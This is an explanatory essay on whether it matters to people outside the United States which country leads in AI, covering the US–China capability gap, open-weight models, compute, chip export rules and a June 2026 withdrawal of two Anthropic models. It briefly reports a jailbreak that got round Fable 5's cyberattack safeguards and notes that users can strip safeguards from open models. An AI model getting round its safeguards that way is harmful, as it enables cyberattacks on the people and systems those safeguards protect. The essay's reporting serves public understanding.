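# Does it matter which country leads in AI? The view from outside the United States

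## What it means to lead in AI, and who leads now

Companies in the United States and China build almost all of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which write software, carry out long tasks on a computer and do a growing share of scientific work. Both governments want their own country to lead, although they and European governments disagree about what the race is for. Nearly four in five people live in neither country. Someone in São Paulo or Warsaw might reasonably ask whether it matters to them which country leads, and whether they would be better off if their own country could build such systems.

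Whether it matters which country leads in AI depends on two separate comparisons, one between an American and a Chinese leader, and the other between any foreign leader and one's own country. A Brazilian may have no preference between the United States and China but still badly want a Brazilian model, while a Pole may care a great deal that the United States stays ahead but think a Polish rival would be a waste of money.

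A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so models soon lose the label. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) use *producer states* for the countries that host developers of frontier models, in practice the United States and China. An *outsider* is a person or country that is neither American nor Chinese. A *middle power* is a country with real economic or diplomatic weight that hosts no leading frontier developer.

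The boundary of that last group is unclear. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) sets it using a threshold from a Californian law: a country hosts a frontier developer if a company based there has used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model. France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere fall below the threshold, so the paper counts France and Canada as middle powers. But computing power is only a rough measure of ability, and some models that most people would call frontier models also fall below the threshold. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimates about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that shook American technology stocks in early 2025, and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-5.

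An *open-weight model* is one that anyone can download and run on their own computers, because its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, are published. The *frontier premium* is how much more useful the best models are than cheap or open alternatives, and it varies with the job. The Swiss canton of Ticino translates confidential documents with a version of Apertus, a Swiss-trained model well below the frontier. *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports that this version does the job better than Meta's Llama Scout. Ticino is exercising *AI sovereignty*, a country's control over the AI it depends on. That control ranges from running someone else's model on domestic machines to training one's own.

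Some arguments about leadership concern AI that may not exist yet. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that does nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people, and *superintelligence* is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. The first country to build either might gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that the country could impose its will on all others. People who expect this will care which country leads for different reasons than people who expect AI mainly to improve office software.

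### Where a model is from

Where AI is "developed" can mean at least four things: where the laboratory is, who owns it, whose law binds it and where the computers are. Google DeepMind is based in London but owned by an American company, and Epoch AI lists its Gemini models under both countries. Which country's law applies can depend on the company's nationality rather than the location of its computers. In June 2026, for example, an American export directive led the developer Anthropic to withdraw its two best models worldwide.

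Two cases show how far the four can drift apart.

| | American-owned data centre in Europe | Chinese open-weight model run in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Probably in the United States | In China |
| Owner | An American company | A Chinese developer made the model; a German firm runs its own copy |
| Law | European law on the site, American law on the parent company | German and EU law on the user, Chinese law on the developer |
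| Computers | In Europe | In Germany |

An American-owned data centre in Europe employs people and buys electricity there, and European regulators can inspect it. But its parent company answers to the US government, and its chips are very likely American designs. A government that builds its own data centre only partly escapes this dependence. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of national AI projects first published in April 2026, finds that such a government has swapped dependence on American cloud companies for dependence on American hardware.

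Of the two models, the Chinese one is more under European control in daily use. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that users who host an open-weight model privately send no data back to its developer. The developer also cannot alter or retire their copy. Beijing could block the next version but could not reach a copy the German firm already hosts. The Chinese developer's remaining influence comes from what it trained into the model before release and any conditions in the licence. If the firm instead used the model through the developer's own online service, the developer would handle the firm's data and could cut off its access.

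### The leader swap

Claims that it would be good or bad for the world if a given country led in AI are hard to assess because they usually involve several changes at once. We can assess them more carefully with a *leader swap*, which means changing only which country leads and asking what would be different for an outsider.

An imaginary chain of clinics in Kenya pays for the world's best model, which is American, to draft patient notes and check prescriptions. If the best model were instead Chinese, equally capable and sold at the same price and on the same terms, with the best American model slightly behind, the clinics would get the same notes at the same cost. But Beijing, rather than Washington, could order the supplier to stop serving Kenya, and a different government might be able to demand the patient records. The model might also answer questions about Taiwan differently, which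 would matter to a Kenyan newspaper but hardly at all to a pharmacist. For the clinics, then, the importance of the change depends on which foreign government is more likely to interfere and on the frontier premium, which here is how much worse off they would be with the second-best model.

Chinese companies give away many of their models, but they are trailing, and some of their reasons for doing so may disappear if they take the lead. Chinese leadership therefore may not mean free models for everybody, as is commonly thought. Openness counts as a difference between the two countries only if it comes from something about China, such as its industrial policy or its crowded home market, and would survive a move to first place. The same caution applies to crediting American companies for being careful when a comfortable lead makes it easier.

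One weakness of this test is that whatever would have put China in the lead, perhaps looser export controls or a war over Taiwan, might matter more to outsiders than the lead itself. Imagining one's own country in the lead is even more complicated, because a country such as Kenya would have had to pay to get there.

### Leading in what?

The United States has the most capable AI models. Epoch AI reports that every model at the frontier of its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, has been American since 2023. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. China has dozens of developers slightly behind them, including a food-delivery company. By CNAS's count, the two countries together account for virtually all of the world's top-ranked models.

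The United States and China also hold about 90 per cent of the computing power needed to develop and run frontier AI. CNAS takes that figure from Epoch data of June 2025, but later figures look similar. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter that also draws on Epoch, gives the United States 75 per cent, China 15, the European Union less than 5 and the rest of the world 5. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at around 11 per cent, based on the electrical power of the chips that Chinese customers own.

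A country's share of AI computing power also depends on whether it is measured by location or by ownership. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, including machines outside the United States. An American-owned data centre in Europe counts towards Europe's share by location and America's share by ownership.

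Neither the United States nor China has the whole supply chain for AI chips. The American company Nvidia controls over 80 per cent of the market for AI processors, according to MUFG, but Stanford HAI, the university institute behind the yearly AI Index, notes that a single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. China is trying to build its own chain, and Gul reports that the food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips. Even so, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, quotes Chinese experts who concede that the country is behind in high-end chips and that domestic chips with incompatible software slow developers down.

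Open-weight models are China's strongest suit. American companies such as Meta pioneered them and Chinese companies now lead, Woodward and Rogoyski write.

Who leads in adoption is harder to say, because it depends on which users are counted. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was the most used model in the month to early October 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch between models, according to China Daily. But OpenRouter is popular with price-conscious programmers, and its figures leave out everyone who uses a company's own app. Among the 25 national model projects that disclose which existing model they build on, 14 use Meta's Llama, according to CNAS, while models from Chinese developers appear in just six countries and were nearly absent before 2025. China installs more industrial robots than the United States, Stanford HAI reports. The United States leads in private AI investment,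 with $285.9 billion in 2025 compared with $12.4 billion in China, according to Stanford figures reported by The Next Web (2026).

### How far behind is China?

Estimates of the lag in months share a basic method, which is to count the time between the release of the best Chinese model and that of the first American model to perform about as well. The difficulty is in judging whether two models perform about equally well.

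CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, borrows a method from school examinations known as item response theory. It treats models as pupils and test tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

P(success) = σ(θ − δ)

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. Fitting this to a large table of successes and failures yields one ability score per model, which CAISI puts on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of success.

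In April 2026 DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the best Chinese model CAISI had tested, scored 800, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that the Chinese model solves half the time. CAISI estimated that the Chinese model lagged by eight months because its closest American match was GPT-5, released about eight months earlier.

DeepSeek's own results imply a gap of about two months. Its estimate differs from CAISI's mostly because the two use different tests. On one set of competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro scores 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 scores 100. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, they score 44 and 78. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included two whose questions are not public, which are good reasons to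 favour its estimate, although it is an agency of the US government and so belongs to one of the two competing countries.

Epoch AI's longer record likewise shows Chinese models trailing American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. There are signs that the gap is narrowing in 2026. AISI found the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind closed models on cyberattack tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Both open models it tested were Chinese and the closed models they matched were American, so the result also compares the two countries, though only on one kind of skill.

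In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), Kimi K3 beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in Arena's rankings for front-end coding, which is building the parts of a website that users see. The newsletter Interconnects estimated that the gap had shrunk from six to nine months, a figure that was debated, to perhaps three to five months.

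A week later, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported less favorable results. It tested Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never took full control of the target, while the best models did so on 20 of the 41 on average. In a simulated break-in to a company's network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not see that performance. A model can therefore match the frontier at building web pages while being far behind at sustained, difficult work.

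Some comparisons give the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound smaller than it is. China Daily cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap fell from 15 per cent earlier in the year to around 3 per cent by the autumn. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year on its index, where GPT-5 scores 150, so a year of progress comes to about 9 per cent of that score. Bloomberg uses a different scale, but a gap of a few per cent can still amount to several months of progress.

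Measuring a lead in months can also mislead, because when the frontier speeds up, a follower can stay the same number of months behind while the difference in ability grows. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, and by eight points. At the frontier's old trend of 14 points a year, gaining eight points would take nearly seven months, so the frontier was presumably climbing faster than that.

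The most recent estimates of the gap differ. Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing, puts it at two to three months in the China Daily article. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that it could reach nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a rival's outputs. A range of three to nine months, and nearer nine for hard tasks, is probably as precise as one can be. This range covers only released models, not what the laboratories keep to themselves.

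Users outside the United States can treat the lag as a measure of how far back they would fall if they lost access to American models. By CAISI's estimate, a company that lost every American model in April 2026 and switched to DeepSeek would have had AI roughly as good as the best available in August 2025.

### How a leader could affect everyone else

AI leadership could plausibly affect people in other countries through five channels. The first is the benefits of AI, such as new medicines and higher productivity, which might spread everywhere or concentrate in the country that built it. The second is access, because a leader that sells AI to the world today can stop selling it. The third is the content of models, because people increasingly get explanations of history and politics from systems whose makers answer to a particular government. The fourth is the military and economic power a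 leader could use against other countries, even those that don't use its products. The fifth is safety. If the most capable systems escape human control, the damage would not stop at the leader's borders, so on safety, which country leads would matter to outsiders only to the extent that one country is more likely than another to let that happen.

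## Does AI spread wherever it is invented?

The benefits of an invention often travel much further than its inventors do. Researchers in London and Oxford discovered penicillin and turned it into a drug, American companies worked out how to make it in bulk, and a patient who takes it in Nairobi today is no worse off because none of those people were Kenyan. The strongest economic case that it matters little which country leads in AI rests on the expectation that AI will spread in the same way. It has four steps:

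1. One person's use of an AI model does not use it up, so everyone can benefit from the same invention.
2. Rivals copy each advance within months, so no country has the best AI to itself for long.
3. Competition passes most of the gain to users instead of inventors.
4. People outside the leading country therefore gain about as much whoever leads.

The claims about sharing, copying and competition are all at least partly true. But the conclusion follows only if people abroad can also get what the leader makes and have the means to use it.

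### One model, many users

In *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, Babic and Wong (2026), two philosophers at the University of Hong Kong, base their case on the fact that many people can share a model. They borrow two terms from economics. A good is *rivalrous* if one person's use leaves less for others, as with a sandwich, and *excludable* if its owner can stop people from using it. Babic and Wong define a race as a contest for something that is rivalrous but not excludable. AI models have the opposite properties. Millions of people can use the same model, but its owner can block any of them, as OpenAI did with users in China.

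Babic and Wong therefore compare AI with a *stag hunt*, a parable from Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, or each can catch a rabbit alone. Suppose a share of the stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a rabbit is worth 1, and a hunter who tries for the stag alone gets nothing. Both do best by hunting the stag together, but a hunter who expects the other to go after a rabbit should do the same. For the United States and China, the stag would be trade in AI that enriches both, plus joint efforts to avoid dangerous mistakes such as overestimating the threat from the other side.

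This describes the software well, but it is less accurate about the contest between countries. Whether two countries are in a stag hunt depends on what each gains from every combination of choices, which we can't work out just from the fact that a model can serve many users. An advantage in breaking codes, for example, is worth having only because the other side lacks it. Running a model is also rivalrous, because it takes chips and electricity. Babic and Wong concede that each extra user imposes some cost, and Woodward and Rogoyski report shortages of AI processors and memory chips. While the shortages last, a clinic in Nairobi is in effect bidding against a bank in New York for time on the same machines.

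Everyone could share the best AI model, but only if its owner and the owner's government let them. For outsiders, this excludability matters more than the fact that the model can be shared.

### How fast rivals catch up

People whom the leading country turns away can use models from the country in second place. The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by three to nine months, and many of them are open-weight. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of measurements, put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on cyberattack skills.

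Public tests probably understate how far behind open models are. *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of roughly eight to ten months on tests with private questions, but four to six months on tests with public ones.

Open models make up for some of this by being cheap. AISI compared what pairs of models cost on cyber tasks that both solved every time. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task, while DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. The difference is smaller for newer models, but Kimi K3 still cost 40 per cent less than Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and placed above it in a general ranking of text models, Axios reported. A school system in Senegal that cannot afford a frontier model for every pupil may gain more from a cheap model that is six months old.

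The joint evaluation of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, gives an idea of where those months matter. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests attacks on flaws in Chrome and gives partial credit for unfinished ones. That put it ahead of GLM-5.2, which scored 24 per cent, but well behind the best closed models. It also trailed them in the simulated break-in, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

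| Simulated break-in | GLM-5.2 (open) | Kimi K3 (open) | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Attempts completed, out of 10 | – | 1 | 6 and 7 |

Kimi K3 got more than half as far as the best closed models on average but finished far less often, because errors compound over a long job. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a model that succeeded on 93 per cent of steps would finish one attempt in ten, while one that succeeded on 98.7 per cent would finish about two in three. The same arithmetic would apply to preparing a company's accounts or planning a clinical trial, so a modest gap in ability can make a model much less useful. However, these results cover one kind of skill, and Kimi K3's overall cyber score is based on ExploitBench alone, so it has a wide margin of error.

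Copying seems to explain part of how followers stay so close. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog post mainly about regulation, estimates that ten times as much computing power gives a lead of one to two years. Recent figures show the United States with five times as much as China, which by that estimate should give it a lead of roughly eight to 17 months. The measured lag is mostly shorter, which fits the post's claim that each country soon picks up, or steals, most of the other's advances. One way is distillation, which The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests may explain Kimi K3's weak results on cyberattacks. Copying could plausibly transfer a rival's skill at web design more easily than its ability to finish a 20-hour job.

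Distillation works only while the copier can get the leader's answers, and it is a poor way to overtake the leader. Interconnects describes open models as perpetually catching up, because the best closed models keep gaining the ability to do more valuable work.

Dangerous abilities spread the same way as useful ones. Open models lag behind closed ones at cyberattacks, and AISI treats this lag as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. A country without access to the closed models faces the attacks at the same time as everyone else but has less chance to prepare.

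### Will the open models keep coming?

Outsiders have no guarantee that free models will keep coming. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading-edge AI grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and a company that gives its models away has to recover that money somehow. Interconnects predicts that many smaller developers will move into niches or change their business plans, because users choose a few successful open models and ignore the rest.

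Governments may also restrict open models. AISI points out that once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can withdraw the model or monitor all its users, and users can remove its safeguards. This argument for restrictions will look stronger to both the Chinese and US governments as open models become more capable. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that open models are both more capable as a fallback and more vulnerable to political decisions than people commonly assume.

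The most immediate threat is to Chinese developers' access to chips. The United States restricts sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies have been able to rent time on such chips in data centres elsewhere. The US Commerce Department's export-control bureau says a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to keep companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026).

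According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, anyone who exports or passes on an advanced chip now needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent. The same applies to companies from Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

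The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 chip rates about 15,800 units, so the limit is around 760 H100s in one data centre or a linked group. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 chips of about the same rating to train V3, released at the end of 2024. Training it on 760 would have taken almost three times as long, and leading models now take far more computing. Chinese developers can still apply for licences, use chips they own or switch to Chinese ones, as Meituan has done. The rule is therefore more likely to slow the supply of open models than to end it.

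The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because American officials fear that buyers there will pass them on to China. Buyers with an American headquarters or parent company can qualify for an exemption. A Brazilian company that wants to build a data centre in São Paulo may therefore now need a US government licence that an American competitor in the same city does not.

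If open releases stopped, users would keep the models they had already downloaded, but those models would fall further behind the frontier each month.

### What a lag costs

The price of being behind depends on how much AI is adding to growth. Suppose that it adds *a* to the yearly growth rate, and that a country uses AI which is *L* years older than the best. That country's output then falls short of what the best AI would have given it by

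loss = 1 − e^(−aL), or roughly a × L when the loss is small.

If AI adds one percentage point to annual growth, a six-month lag lowers output by 0.01 × 0.5, or about 0.5 per cent. If AI adds ten points, which is an extreme assumption, the same lag lowers output by about 5 per cent. The table gives the loss after five years, both if the lag stays at six months and if it grows.

| Lag behind the best AI | AI adds 1 point a year | AI adds 10 points a year |
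|---|---|---|
| Stays at six months | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Starts at six months and grows by three months a year | 1.7% | 16% |
| Starts at six months, and no new models arrive | 5.4% | 42% |

A constant half-year lag is easy to tolerate, because every benefit still arrives. Even if AI added ten percentage points to annual growth, ten years of it would multiply the leader's output by 2.7 and the follower's by 2.6, on top of ordinary growth. A lag that keeps growing is dangerous, and much more so when AI is improving the economy quickly.

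These losses fall only on people who have to use second-best models. A Kenyan clinic that buys the leader's model has no lag, whether the leader is American or Chinese.

Companies take years to reorganise around a new technology, but the formula assumes that a better model raises output as soon as it arrives. If AI adds one percentage point a year to output, taking five years to adopt it lowers output by about 5 per cent, ten times the loss from using a model that is six months old.

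### Steam, electricity and the slow part

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding focuses on adoption in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Scholars have often explained the rise of great powers by *leading sectors*, new industries in which the country that innovates first collects the profits. Ding looks instead at *general-purpose technologies*, such as electricity, which can improve work in almost every industry. The benefits take decades to arrive and go mainly to the countries that adopt these technologies most widely. Ding argues that to do this, a country needs many competent engineers more than a few brilliant inventors.

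James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but economic historians find that steam added little to British growth until after about 1830, and many mills kept using water power. France had scientists as good as Britain's, but in Ding's account, Britain pulled ahead because it had more mechanics who could build, adapt and repair machinery across many trades. Britain tried to keep its lead by law, banning skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricting exports of machinery until 1843. Belgium industrialised early anyway, with help from British mechanics who had emigrated.

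Electricity took nearly as long to spread. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors supplied only about 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900 and about half by 1920. The economic historian Paul David attributed the delay to the layout of factories, where one big steam engine drove every machine through shafts and belts. The large gains came only when owners rebuilt their factories to give each machine its own motor. Germany had some of the world's best electrical and chemical companies, but the United States became the leading industrial economy. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and standardised parts through American industry, and to the many ordinary engineers trained by American colleges.

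Klaassen and McDonald (2026), in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, apply Ding's argument to AI. They think that models close to the frontier can greatly raise productivity in factories, hospitals and banks if companies use them widely, and they cite an MIT report that 95 per cent of AI deployments in the United States had no measurable effect on profit or loss. That figure predates this year's models and may well be out of date, but it suggests that companies in the same country as the world's best laboratories can still gain little from AI. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, likewise see the adoption of frontier AI in government and the economy as the race in which middle powers can compete and even lead.

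If Ding is right, an outsider should worry less about which country invents the best model and more about schools, electricity and management at home. His theory doesn't imply that outsiders will all gain equally. Denmark will probably get far more out of AI than Chad, whether the United States or China leads.

Unlike steam engines and electric motors, however, AI might be able to install itself. Agents that can rewrite a company's software and redesign its procedures could cut the time adoption takes from decades to a few years, which would make a six-month lead matter more. AI can also help build better AI, which could let a leader extend its advantage in a way that owning the best dynamo never did. The history of electricity is therefore a weaker guide if AGI arrives soon than if AI remains a tool that people have to learn to use.

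### Who keeps the gain

The best-known evidence that inventors keep little of the value they create comes from a 2004 paper by the economist William Nordhaus. He estimated that innovators in American business captured about 2.2 per cent of the total gain from innovation between 1948 and 2001. Nearly all the rest went to consumers, mostly through lower prices. He got this figure by estimating that innovators at first kept about 7 per cent of the gain and that imitation then cut their extra profits by about a fifth each year. As a rough check, at those rates, an innovator would collect a little over 2 per cent of a steady gain over 15 years.

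Whether AI companies will do better depends largely on how fast others can copy them. A company that began with 30 per cent of the gain and lost half its share to imitators every year would keep only 4 per cent of the gain over 15 years. If nobody could imitate it, it would keep the full 30 per cent. The claim that users keep most of the gain therefore depends heavily on rivals catching up quickly.

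AI companies have competed fiercely so far. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* argues that rivalry between similar models passes most of the new value to users, who can pay far less than a model is worth to them. It reports that Anthropic expected an operating profit of about $559 million on revenue of $10.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, a margin of about 5%. That is thin for a company with some of the best models in the world, although one quarter is weak evidence about an industry that is still spending heavily to grow.

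Companies further up the supply chain have profited much more from the AI boom than AI developers have. Nvidia made a net profit of about $73 billion on revenue of $130 billion in the year to January 2025.

An average for earlier inventions also may not apply to AI. A developer can keep its best model on its own computers and charge for every use, which the inventor of a better plough could not do. If AI replaces paid workers, its sellers could charge companies a good part of what they now pay in wages. And Nordhaus's 2.2 per cent covers only profits above a normal return. It leaves out the salaries of AI researchers and the ordinary earnings of data centres, which are a large part of what a country gains by hosting the industry.

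If AI eventually added $10 trillion a year to world output, even 2.2 per cent of that would be $220 billion a year.

### When close behind is good enough

A lag in months matters only if the newer models do something useful that the older ones cannot. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, therefore uses the frontier premium instead, meaning how much more useful the newest models are than older ones. It describes four possible worlds, in which the premium is small or large and progress at the frontier is slow or fast.

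Chokepoint World combines fast progress with a large premium. One company or a few build systems that others cannot easily copy, partly because the developers have learned to block distillation and guard their methods. The United States keeps its lead in chips, the gap with China widens, and Washington has the ability and the incentive to limit who gets the best models. The other three scenarios differ in the speed of progress or the size of the premium, and the strength of the argument for indifference varies among them.

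| Scenario | Progress | Premium | Does it matter little who leads? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Yes. Everyone can get good enough AI, and there is time to adopt it |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Mostly. Models are easy to get, but countries that adapt slowly fall behind |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Only for ordinary work. For the hardest jobs, customers depend on the leader's goodwill |
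| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | No. Rivals cannot copy the leader, and competition no longer protects users |

Winter-Levy and colleagues note that the speed of progress and the premium on being ahead are linked, since huge spending on computing could increase both. They see the beginnings of Chokepoint World in the restrictions that the United States imposed in June 2026 and soon lifted.

How much it matters which country leads in AI can depend on the job. For translation, customer service and simple programming, a cheap open model is often good enough, so users in other countries have little reason to care who made the best one. In cybersecurity, the best model's advantage is already large, judging by the Kimi K3 results, and the same may be true of long scientific projects. A Moroccan bank could therefore be very worried about which country leads when it considers its security, but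 not its call centre.

Anton Leicht, who co-wrote *The Race Worth Winning*, expects the premium to grow. In an interview posted by Reed, he argued that once frontier AI becomes a core input to the economy, the countries that own it will keep pulling further ahead. The measured lag does not support this view yet, since it has generally shrunk in 2026, but the premium can grow even if the lag in months stays the same.

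### What users do not get

Where foreigners can buy or download good AI, much of its value will appear in their own countries. Forethought, a research group, argues that if other countries have access to frontier models, most of the value AI adds should arise outside the United States, because most of the inputs AI needs to work with are there. Given that access, the argument is a good reason to expect large gains for outsiders. But a country that only uses AI will still miss some of the income from making it.

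Profits are the most obvious part. Suppose AI raises a country's output by 10 per cent and foreign suppliers charge a fifth of the gain. The country is still far better off, but every year it sends 2 per cent of its original output abroad, comparable to what many countries spend on imported oil. It can get some of this back by owning shares in the suppliers, though poorer countries have less to invest. Norway's oil fund has held more than 1 per cent of Nvidia, and Forethought suggests middle powers could buy stakes in frontier developers once they go public.

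Tax revenue is harder to recover. In Poland roughly a third of what an employer spends on a worker goes to the state in income tax and social contributions. If a company in Kraków replaces a clerk with an American or Chinese AI service, the Polish state can charge value-added tax on the service and tax the company's higher profits. But it gets little from the profits of the foreign supplier, which pays most of its tax elsewhere. Whether the Polish budget gains or loses depends mainly on whether the clerk finds another job.

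Some countries now rely on income from selling the kind of work that AI does. Call centres and other outsourced office services bring in roughly 8 per cent of the Philippines' national income. Cheaper AI may help a Filipino hospital but hurt a Filipino call centre, and if the call centre's customers are in the United States, the savings go there too.

Most of this would be the same whichever foreign country led. Profits that go to Hangzhou are as hard for the Philippines to tax as profits that go to San Francisco. Where the profits go matters much more when the alternative to a foreign leader is one's own country. But *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, published by the Oxford Martin School, argues that mid-sized economies probably cannot overcome the barriers to building frontier AI alone, because computing power, talent, data and ownership of models are all so concentrated.

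Skilled jobs are perhaps the hardest thing to regain. Adapting AI to hospitals, ports and tax offices takes capable engineers, and every country that uses AI well will employ some. But the people who design chips and train frontier models mostly work near the leading companies, where they learn things they can later take to a new firm in the same city. Klaassen and McDonald describe a similar loss in the United States, whose chip designers no longer learned from the people who made the chips after it moved manufacturing to Asia. A country that has only ever bought AI would never have had that knowledge, and its most ambitious computer scientists would have good reason to leave.

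## Can the leading country cut others off?

A country that buys its AI abroad also needs a foreign government's permission to keep using it. On 12 June 2026 the US government withdrew that permission for two of the world's most capable models, three days after their release. The case for worrying about such dependence goes like this:

1. Hospitals, companies and ministries in other countries come to rely on foreign AI models.
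2. The government of the country that hosts the developer can lawfully stop the supply.
3. It will sometimes want to.
4. Replacements are worse or take time to arrange.
5. Outsiders therefore have good reason to care which government hosts the leading developers.

Since June, it has been clear that a government can cut off the supply and sometimes will, although whether the United States acted legally is unsettled. It is less clear how much harm a cut-off does, or whether outsiders would be any safer if China led.

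### Watching and cutting off

Global networks for money and information tend to grow around a few hubs, because most newcomers want to connect where others already are. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, argue that a government with authority over a hub can use it against others in two ways. It can watch what passes through, which they call the *panopticon effect*, or shut someone out, which they call the *chokepoint effect*. Besides having the hub on its territory, the government needs laws and agencies that can make the hub's owner obey.

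Farrell and Newman's two main cases are bank payments and the internet. Banks send each other payment instructions through SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative. When the United States and its European allies agreed, they could both read the messages and expel a country's banks, as they did with Iran's in 2012. On the internet, American agencies could get data from American companies, but Farrell and Newman found that the United States lacked the domestic institutions to demand that another country be disconnected.

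A model that runs on its developer's computers is open to both kinds of pressure. When a clinic in Nairobi uses an American model to tidy up a patient's notes, the notes go to the developer, and an American investigator with a court order may be able to get them. Anthropic required that customer data for Fable 5, one of the two models it withdrew in June, be kept for 30 days so that it could detect misuse. That is a sensible precaution, but it also creates records that investigators can request. The clinic also needs the developer's computers for every new answer, so the developer can cut it off at any time.

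The United States' export-control system turned out to be suitable for cutting countries off from AI, and the United States needed no ally's agreement to use it. Before this year, it was reasonable to guess that cutting off access to AI would be as hard as cutting off access to the internet.

*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as a way to gain a bargaining advantage, which a government can do without cutting anyone off. For example, a Brazilian trade negotiator who knows that the other side could disable Brazil's hospital software may make concessions without being threatened.

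### Nineteen days in June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, a scheme in which organisations use Anthropic's models to find and repair flaws in important software. According to Al Jazeera (2026), 200 institutions in 15 countries had already received access to an earlier version.

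Researchers at Amazon then found a *jailbreak*, a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of it. On the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, quotes it at length. Anthropic now needed a licence to supply either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed.

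American export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The order, which made no exception for allies, therefore applied to a German working in Chicago and to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Americans also lost access to the models, which was not the order's stated aim. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

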